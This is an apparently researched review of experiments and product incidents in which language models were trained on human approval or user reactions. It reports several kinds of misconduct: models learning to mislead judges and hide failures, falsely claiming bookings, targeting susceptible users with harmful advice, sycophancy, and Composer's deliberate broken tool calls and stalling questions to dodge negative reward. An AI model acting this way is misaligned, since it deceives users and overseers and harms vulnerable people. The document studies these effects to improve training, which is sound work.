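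Satisfaction is also rarely the only reward. If the developer adds an automatic test that contributes 0.9√q to the score in the effort example, the share of effort going into quality rises from 10% to 64%. This assumes the test measures quality perfectly. A real test might count the records without checking the backup, and the agent would then neglect the backup. Giving more weight to whatever the reward measures badly isn't a safe remedy. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a paper on managers' pay, argues that larger rewards for a poorly measured part of the job encourage more gaming and misallocate more resources. It suggests choosing managers whose own leanings offset the distortion. A developer might similarly start from a model that already tends to be thorough.

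Formal incentive models also tend to leave out judgement. Gibbons and Kaplan describe how people who deal with each other repeatedly can reward good work that no auditor could verify, because both want the relationship to continue. An owner who uses the same agent for years might similarly reward it with more work. But the owner can only reward good work they eventually see, so this doesn't help with a backup that nobody ever needs.

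Finally, raters may learn what a silent log means. If the agent in the CUDA example always hides its errors, a silent log always means a failure, and a rater who found this out would value the log at −5 instead of −2. Hiding a failure would then score worse than admitting it, and further training would discourage hiding. But raters have to discover some of the hidden failures first, and users who can check very little of the work learn slowly. They would also have to keep learning, because each round of training can change what a silent log means.

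## Experiments that trained language models on human approval

In theory, training on approval favours work that only looks good whenever raters can't tell it from good work. To test this, researchers need to reward a model for real or simulated approval and separately measure whether its work is good. Several teams have done this since 2024, mostly with small language models and short tasks.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

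*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, all native English speakers, and each had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, which the researchers checked against reliable answers in the reading task and a full set of tests in the programming task.

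Asking people to rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between judges.

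| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers and programs were barely more correct after training. With the first reward, judges were wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

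Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable. It also picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves partway through. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so judges gave up reading the code and relied on tests, which the code often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3%, but it was clearly organised, so the mistake was easy to find.

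### The time limit and the reward

The judges had three minutes for a passage that most adults would need about fifteen minutes to read. The researchers didn't vary the limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how many errors judges would have caught with more time. An owner with a week to inspect a migrated database might do better than these judges, but might also spend less than three minutes on it.

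But the time limit alone can't explain the results. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions. These models became more correct, and the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less than with the flawed rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this was partly because the model hadn't been trained to explain itself well, so judges often chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as disapproval. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought that the flawed rewards produced better models.

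The choice of reward therefore mattered a great deal. In the first reading run, the people whose verdicts trained the reward model had no time limit, so hurried labels weren't the problem. The programming reward was an incomplete automatic test, not human approval, so the programming result is also a warning about tests that cover only the easy cases.

### Rerunning the experiment with the full story

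In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more basic problem in the code. The reward models for the reading task weren't given the passage, so they couldn't identify the right answer. The model in training was given only about the first tenth of a typical passage, which wasn't enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. It could therefore do little to raise its reward except argue more persuasively. When the critics repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

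Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Training on the reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on other details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

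*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team wrote that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article, and that many developers also shorten long inputs. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its training as standard practice.

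The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not use human judges. They found that the programming experiment had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun it. The original judges saw the full passage and still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the critique does not overturn that result. It mainly casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce a model that has this effect on judges. The critics, including Carroll, who also co-led the study by Williams and colleagues, accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

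Withholding the story from the reward model is a mistake if the aim is to teach reading comprehension, but it puts the reward model in much the same position as the owner of the migrated database, who reads a report and can't inspect the records. The agent can read the whole database, though, so the closest comparison is an experiment in which the model has access to the facts and the rater doesn't.

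### When only the assistant knows the facts

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues set up this situation in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, while customers had to ask whether, for example, a television had 8K resolution. A language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations right after deciding what to buy. The researchers separately scored each outcome: 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

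As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose and their true score fell, ending below zero in the main experiment. The researchers then divided 200 real people between a model trained this way and a comparison model. The comparison model was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing how their purchase turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
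|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer the second model. But participants who used the first model did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Participants' first ratings were significantly correlated with their true scores only for the second model.

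The participants were real people, but the researchers gave them their shopping requirements, and the assistant's replies were written in advance. The participants also learned the truth within minutes, much sooner than most owners discover a missing record. The human study compared two trained models, so the evidence that training lowered the true score comes from the simulation.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked at what one of these models told customers about the feature they wanted, using 1,200 scenarios of each kind.

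| What the assistant's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, when the assistant said that a product had a feature, its information supported the claim 73% of the time. After training, this fell to 39%, barely above the 33% that a customer would get by assuming that every product had the feature.

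The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that these beliefs had changed much less than its claims. This measures beliefs only indirectly, but it suggests that a model could do well on a developer's quiz and still mislead customers.

Approval training improved a model when both the model and the reward model had the evidence, and made one less truthful when only the model had it. These experiments used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of who had the evidence, but the shop experiment is closer to delegated work.

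### Learning which users to mislead

Real users vary more in their reactions than the shop's customers did. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. Besides the booking assistant that learned to claim it had made reservations when it hadn't, they trained models to talk with people about personal problems, to advise people who were considering something harmful, and to discuss politics. Each experiment started from the same small model, Llama 3 8B, and used language models to play the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model towards the best-rated and away from the worst-rated. The new model was then used in the next round.

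Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One model told a chef with a history of heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. Another encouraged a transplant patient to skip anti-rejection medicine. The booking assistant lied even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

The researchers had designed the users to reward such answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. They relaxed that assumption by making only 2% of the users in the personal-problems setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model, which could read notes about each user's character, learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. For example, it told a man described as independent to examine the causes of his anger, but told an otherwise identical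 man described as gullible that his staff and family were weak.

Training can favour harmful answers even when only 2% of users are susceptible to them. Suppose a harmful answer raises a susceptible user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one. Giving it to everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, but giving it only to the susceptible users would raise the average by 0.02 points, so training favours targeting them. A developer watching the average rating would see nothing unusual because it barely moves.

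In other runs, half of the users were susceptible and the notes were less helpful. Models could still learn to distinguish users by subtle differences in their first message or by their reply to the model's first answer, though this was harder in some of these runs. An agent that works for the same owner for months has much better clues. It could learn to test backups only for owners who ask about them. None of these experiments tested this, but it would require the same kind of learning. Paid annotators are harder to single out, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

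### Filters and safety training

One remedy Williams and colleagues tried was mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the personal-problems setting, but they improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, so it looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, since most of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible.

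The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the personal-problems and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

With the filter, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that it had made bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking. When a user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles, it hid the technical error, agreed that subtitles could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. Similarly, a filter that catches the word "verified" in an agent's report might teach the agent to persuade the owner that verification is unnecessary.

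GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, and a better filter would probably catch more of this. But a filter that reads only the conversation can't detect that 100 records are missing.

### Competing for an audience

Training on approval does not always make a model drastically less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the one the majority preferred. A separate model then compared the messages with the original product description, biography or news article.

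Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one model's social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, a 188.6% increase from a low base. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, so something the model learned from simulated people also worked on real ones. However, misrepresentation in this model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, most of the gain would have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing.

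The difference from the imitation shop may come from what the audience wanted. A customer who asks whether a television has 8K resolution wants to hear yes, so when the true answer is no, the easiest way to please them is to lie. A sales pitch can be made more attractive in many honest ways. A migration report can also be made clearer without becoming less honest, but its owner, like the customer, hopes for a particular answer, which is that all 5,000 records arrived.

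### What real users' comments can teach

Approval is less misleading when users say what was wrong. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) reports that training on real users' feedback improved a model on IFEval, which automatically checks whether it follows instructions, and on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with another model's. Better presentation alone is unlikely to explain the IFEval gain. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed. The researchers attribute this partly to how little of the feedback concerned such questions.

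They also compared real feedback with simulated feedback from another dataset. The simulated feedback was more plentiful and more useful. In that dataset, 97.0% of the tasks came with feedback that was relevant, diagnostic, specific and actionable. Experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how fast a model would learn from real ones, whether it is learning to do better work or to mislead.

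In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared answers that models revised with and without users' feedback. Models fixed the targeted problems significantly more often with the feedback, but language models acting as judges frequently preferred the uncorrected answers. The researchers studied revisions rather than training, but if the same thing happens after training, studies that rely on such judges will underestimate how much models can learn from user feedback.

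A comment such as "the prices are in the wrong currency" gives a model much more information than a two-star rating, but users can only comment on problems they have noticed.

### Longer tasks and stronger models

These experiments provide little direct evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps and found that this produced no significantly more harmful behaviour than training on conversations of one or two steps. They don't consider this reassuring, because training was so unstable that the method probably wasn't optimising well.

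Researchers sometimes train agents over many steps with simulated users without rewarding user satisfaction. In *MUA-RL* (2025), an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools. It earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task according to its instructions and 0 otherwise, and the customer plays no part in the scoring. Success in training such agents is therefore not evidence that satisfaction is a good reward.

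The models that Wen, Liang, Williams, El and their colleagues trained on approval had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. The rerun of the reading task suggests that a stronger model can more often earn approval by doing the job properly, but such a model may also be better at writing a convincing report when it has failed. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger. The researchers also optimised mainly for one signal, whereas developers usually combine several.

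This kind of learning is still possible with current agents. In the study by Li and colleagues, simulated users rated failed attempts to change a site 3.55 out of 5 on average before seeing the result and 2.39 after. Leaving aside cases where the user had asked the agent to stop, training on the first rating would reward work that the user would later rate lower.

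## Products trained on live user feedback

Several companies have trained models on the reactions of people using their products. The results range from a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days to coding models that fixed more bugs in independent tests. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and some disclose much more than others.

### When users' ratings outweigh other rewards

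In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on Friday 25 April. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

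OpenAI trains these models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

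Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a non-flattering one, and each of three changes narrows that gap by 0.4 points. After any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.6 points lower, so testing the changes separately reveals no problem. But when all three are combined, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to reinforce flattery.

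OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This explanation is about when people give ratings rather than how much weight the ratings get. Users can enjoy praise for a bad plan and rate it highly before the plan fails. Both explanations may be right, but OpenAI described its findings as an early assessment and published no comparison with the same update without the thumbs ratings, so we don't know how much of the problem the ratings caused.

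Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, but that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly repeated the measure that training had just raised. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

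OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, to run optional early trials in some cases, and to emphasise long-term satisfaction more. This last change should help with flattery, because someone who talks to a chatbot every day may notice that it agrees with everything. It would help less with an untested backup, because the owner may be just as happy with it a year later.

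Han and colleagues at Meta directly varied the weight on users' ratings, whereas the GPT-4o case doesn't show how much weight is too much. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how strongly training rewarded responses likely to receive a heart from the user. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Meta then assigned real users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

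| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Its 16% drop is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that training maintained helpfulness and safety. The safety score also fell. Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain amounts to only about 280 more per million messages.

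The increase in "bye" has a simple explanation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a reaction such as copying an answer appears only if the user likes the answer and also acts on that feeling. For hearts,

P(heart) = P(pleased) × P(taps a heart, if pleased).

Meta's users often tapped a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A model can therefore get more hearts by ending conversations, which raises the second factor without pleasing anyone more. The most heavily trained version sometimes produced several goodbyes in a row. Both trained versions also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

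Hearts still carry some information. New users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, although people who enjoy chatting may do more of both. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where enjoyment is a large part of what users want, so a more cheerful tone may be an improvement there. A cheerful tone doesn't help someone waiting for a database, and a habit of wrapping up early would be harmful.

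### Loopholes in how the developer counts reactions

Cursor's agent, Composer, writes and edits code, so its users' reactions are closer to a judgement of finished work. After training on those reactions, Cursor runs the new version through its own tests, including one called CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. Jackson and colleagues report that the whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Because the cycle is so short, the feedback is about almost the same model as the one being trained. Older feedback would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

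In trials with users of Composer 1.5, this training increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The delay before a response also fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without baselines or margins of error. Cursor also tracks kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as feedback, so improving them shows that the training worked as intended but not necessarily that the code got better. Still, a kept edit is better evidence of good code than a heart, because the programmer has to keep working with the edit.

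In Cursor's earlier work on its autocomplete feature, Tab, Jackson and colleagues found that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers typed about as much as before, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions. Nearly all of the improvement came from showing them fewer unwanted suggestions.

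Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One relied on Cursor originally throwing out any training example that contained an incorrect tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, so that it wouldn't receive a negative reward.

Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt scores 0. An honest attempt with a chance p of success scores 2p − 1 on average, so a broken tool call, which gets the attempt discarded, scores higher whenever p is below one half. Tab's reward also gives 0 for showing no suggestion, but this is harmless because the programmer loses little. A programmer who asks an agent for a feature and gets a broken tool call is left without the feature. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

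In the other loophole, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never stopped favouring further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through routine monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the agent's behaviour.

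Meta's reward instead discouraged questions, and the thumbs-up data in *CharacterFlywheel* also counted against them. Training on users' reactions can produce too many questions or too few, and which one seems to depend on details of how the developer counts those reactions. None of these rewards measured whether a question was worth asking. A migration agent might therefore learn to ask the owner about every old record or none, regardless of what the owner wants.

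Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to get something done will object, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. Both of Composer's hacks fit this argument, since users had asked for code and didn't get it. But these hacks were easy to see. If an agent writes working code but skips a hidden safety check, its edit stays in the codebase and users don't complain, so the same monitoring would show nothing unusual.

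Cursor also trains on synthetic tasks, not just users' reactions. It used 25 times as many of these tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. Some are based on real codebases with large sets of tests, so the agent's work can fail the tests even when it looks fine to a user.

### Corrections from senior engineers

The most convincing success comes from the Qwen Team at Alibaba. Its paper *The Verification Horizon* argues that every alternative to user feedback for judging an agent's work has a serious weakness. Tests cover only a small part of what the user wants, a stronger agent can learn to exploit a language model that grades it, and careful expert review is too slow to use at scale. Users know what they wanted, and the team considers their judgements relatively hard to game because those judgements depend on whether the work is useful in practice.

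The team tested this on 125,528 working sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. It divided the sessions into 535,737 rounds, each with one message from the engineer and everything the assistant did in response. A language model labelled the messages without seeing the assistant's reasoning or its lengthy tool output. The model had to cite the engineer's words as evidence, classify any complaint by type and judge whether the complaint was fair.

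Negative labels outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one. The labelling model was highly confident in 81.8% of the negative labels, compared with 18.7% of the neutral ones. This makes complaints a better source of training data than silence, which could mean approval, indifference or an unnoticed fault.

The complaints were mostly about substance.

| Type of complaint | Share of complaints |
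|---|---|
| Mistake in carrying out the work | 56.6% |
| Misunderstood request | 21.1% |
| Something left out | 8.9% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.3% |
| Slow or roundabout work | 4.9% |
| Poor communication | 2.1% |

The engineers often identified the fault as well. One wrote that the height of a page element was still unrestricted, and another that the text to change was in the popup, not the list. Some just pasted the error message they got when they ran the code, so the computer had already done part of the checking. Half of the sessions ended within three rounds and 90% within eight. A fairly small share of the complaints were about omissions, but the data can't show whether the assistant rarely left things out or the engineers rarely noticed when it did.

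The labelling model rated 98.9% of the engineers' judgements reasonable. This is weak evidence that the judgements were right, because the model read the conversation and didn't run the code.

The team compared three ways of training on these sessions. The simplest was to imitate everything the assistant had done, including work that the engineers rejected. Another gave slightly more weight to approved work and slightly less to rejected work. The third, Span-KTO, treats each stretch of output with the same label as a unit, or span. It calculates

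r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen copy),

where both are probabilities of producing that span. Training pushes r above a running average for approved spans and below it for rejected ones. The push weakens once r is far from the average, so the model doesn't spend most of its training suppressing a few blunders that it has already become unlikely to repeat. The model simply imitates neutral spans. Every action in a span still shares one label, but most spans here were short compared with a two-day job.

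Rejected work was also useful for imitation, likely in part because an answer with a serious mistake still contains a good deal of competent code. Leaving out rejected work lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving it a weight of 0.8 raised the score to 44.4%. A weight of 0.5 gave 35.1%, so the results were sensitive to the exact weight.

Span-KTO did best on all five coding benchmarks. On Aone-bench, an internal software engineering test, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the score rose from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on a multilingual version of that test by 7.8 percentage points. On OctoBench, which tests instruction following, the score rose from 62.3% to 67.4%, and the simple reweighting did almost as well.

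The benchmark gain is better evidence than more hearts or fewer complaints, because the benchmarks don't depend on whether anyone liked the answers. Plain imitation used the same sessions, so extra data can't explain the gain. The exact figures probably overstate the gain somewhat, since the team compared the best version from each method and used benchmark scores to choose Span-KTO's settings.

Models can also exploit loopholes in tests. In a separate experiment, the team found that one of its models passed 28.57% of tasks across three SWE-bench tests while taking a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. Part of Span-KTO's gain would be spurious if user feedback made such shortcuts more common, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

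Span-KTO also changed how the model behaved when it failed. On unsolved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a language model acting as judge scored the Span-KTO model 26.5% higher for communication and 34.5% higher for efficiency than a model trained by plain imitation. Many of the models in the approval experiments, by contrast, learned to hide their failures. The difference may be that the engineers could run the code, so a false claim of success would have led to another complaint.

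### Useful corrections and unreliable praise

Research on ordinary chatbots also suggests that corrections are more useful for training than praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified user messages from a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% asked for another attempt with some feedback on what to change, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. The researchers had a model rewrite its answers using this feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions.

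They tested a similar method on mathematics problems, using simulated users who named the step that contained an error but didn't correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, so knowing where the mistake was helped even without the right answer. But the simulated users got the location from people who had checked each step of the solutions, which made their feedback much more reliable than a typical user's. With real conversations, the researchers found it essential to filter out poor examples.

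Praise is rarer, and it isn't always deserved. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of the conversations, they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Han and colleagues found the same bias in heart reactions, which users seldom gave to refusals, even justified ones.

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) compares shoppers' ratings with their behaviour on eBay, using machine translations of product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers had given 148,000 star ratings, and half of the titles had five stars. On a sample of 1,000 titles, the shoppers' ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with those of bilingual experts. Training on the shoppers' ratings produced no significant improvement. The experts also disagreed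 considerably with one another, so stars may be a poor way for anyone to rate a product title.

The researchers then tried a reward based on what shoppers did. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the reward was the share of the title's words that also appeared in the search. Training on this improved the translations according to a standard measure of translation quality. The shoppers hadn't judged the translation at all. By typing their own word for a bicycle lock, they had supplied something they knew better than any expert, which was what they call the thing they want to buy. (There were also more than twice as many clicks as rated titles, which may explain part of the difference.)

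### What the successful cases had in common

| Feedback | Who gave it | What they could check | Evidence apart from users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs on ChatGPT | General public | Whether they liked the answer | More sycophancy |
| Hearts on Meta's chatbot | General public | Tone and enjoyment | Lower helpfulness and safety scores |
| Stars on eBay translations | Shoppers | Little, unless they read both languages | No significant gain |
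| Clicks on eBay | Shoppers | Whether the product matched their search | Better translations |
| Reactions to Composer | Programmers | The code, usually within an hour | Internal tests for regressions |
| Messages to Qwen's assistant | Senior engineers | The code, by running it | Gains on five benchmarks |

Feedback worked best when experts could check the work quickly and say what was wrong with it, and when the developer had a separate test of quality. The eBay clicks show that feedback from non-experts can also work if it reveals something they know. In the other cases, these conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most. The Qwen Team's engineers could write specific complaints because they understood the code and could run it immediately, but nobody has repeated the experiment with shop owners.

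Unlike the other conditions, independent tests let the developer find out when users' judgements are misleading, without improving the judgements themselves. OpenAI had many tests, but none for the behaviour that its new reward encouraged.

A simulation in Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of whether the user can see the outcome. Small language models worked through tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the user, as judged by a separate model that read the users' reactions. In an imitation online shop, the simulated users knew whether each purchase was right. After two weeks, four of the five models trained this way scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 for models trained on true outcomes. The fifth scored 0 after training on its first night on a failed attempt that the user had politely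 thanked it for.

In a customer service test, simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. One customer, for example, sincerely thanked an agent that hadn't completed a request to cancel all upcoming flights. Over 30 simulated days, the task completion rate fell from 23% to 4% for the larger of the two models tested.

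Before training, customers clearly approved of 30% of failures on airline tasks but only 6% of successes. This may be partly because some of these tasks required the agent to refuse the request.

The two tests involved different tasks, so the contrast between them is less clear than it looks. Training on true outcomes also lowered the larger model's overall success rate in customer service, to 13%. With only three runs of each kind, chance could explain the gap between 13% and 4%. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where models trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions at 2%. Even in the shop, the four successful models had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Only about two attempts a day had earned clear approval, and Kongsilp could not establish whether this caused the decline.

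The owner of the migrated database is in the same position as the airline customers, and a developer who reads the owner's reaction perfectly will learn only that the owner is pleased. The owner's next message is about a mailing list and adds little to this. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method in which follow-ups unrelated to the previous answer have almost no effect on the model. That is safer than counting the message as praise, but the agent still doesn't learn that 100 records are missing.

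The Qwen Team's choices suggest a similar limit. For its longest tasks, in which an agent builds a complete program from a written description, the team used an automated evaluator instead of user feedback.

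## Ways to get a better signal

To find out about the missing records, a developer needs evidence other than the owner's first reaction. Markets for repairs and medical treatment had this problem long before AI, and economists have tested several remedies in laboratory experiments.

### What kept expert sellers honest

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students play a market game for 16 rounds, half as customers and half as expert sellers. In each round a customer had a 50% chance of needing an expensive treatment, which cost the seller 6 points. Otherwise a cheap one costing 2 points was enough. Only the seller knew which the customer needed. An adequate treatment was worth 10 points to the customer and an inadequate one nothing. A seller could save 4 points by giving the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one.

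The researchers tried every combination of four conditions:

- Liability meant that the seller had to provide an adequate treatment.
- Verifiability meant that the customer could see which treatment they had received, so the seller had to charge the price for that one.
- Reputation meant that customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition meant that customers could choose among four sellers.

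In markets with no reputation or competition, liability raised the rate at which customers and sellers traded from about half the time to more than 80%. It also raised the share of the possible gains from trade that they achieved from below 20% to above 80%.

Verifiability didn't work as well, although in theory it should have. A seller who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one earns 4 points either way and has no reason to cheat, so customers should insist on prices like these, but few sellers offered them. Most set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and they gave it to 60% of the customers who needed the expensive one, compared with 53% when customers couldn't see the treatment. Reputation also had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient. Even without liability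 or verifiability, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment every time.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports nearly the same game played with copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both customers and sellers. The table shows how often sellers in markets with competition but no liability chose the cheap treatment for customers who needed the expensive one. The human figures come from the 2011 experiment.

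| What customers could see | Human sellers | GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | GPT-5.1 told to maximise the joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 73% | 100% | 6% |
| Prices and who the seller was | 64% | 87% | 3% |
| Prices and which treatment they got | 53% | 100% | 3% |
| All three | 36% | 99% | 13% |

Among human sellers, reputation and verifiability together halved cheating, so they have some value when sellers compete. But customers in this game learned after every round whether the treatment had worked, and the owner of the database gets no such feedback. The AI sellers with no stated goal hardly responded to either condition. Their AI customers looked mainly at price and kept buying from sellers who cheated, so cheating remained profitable.

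One sentence in the seller's instructions had a far larger effect than the market's rules. Developers can easily add such a sentence, but training may override it. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the booking assistant learned to lie despite an instruction not to give false information.

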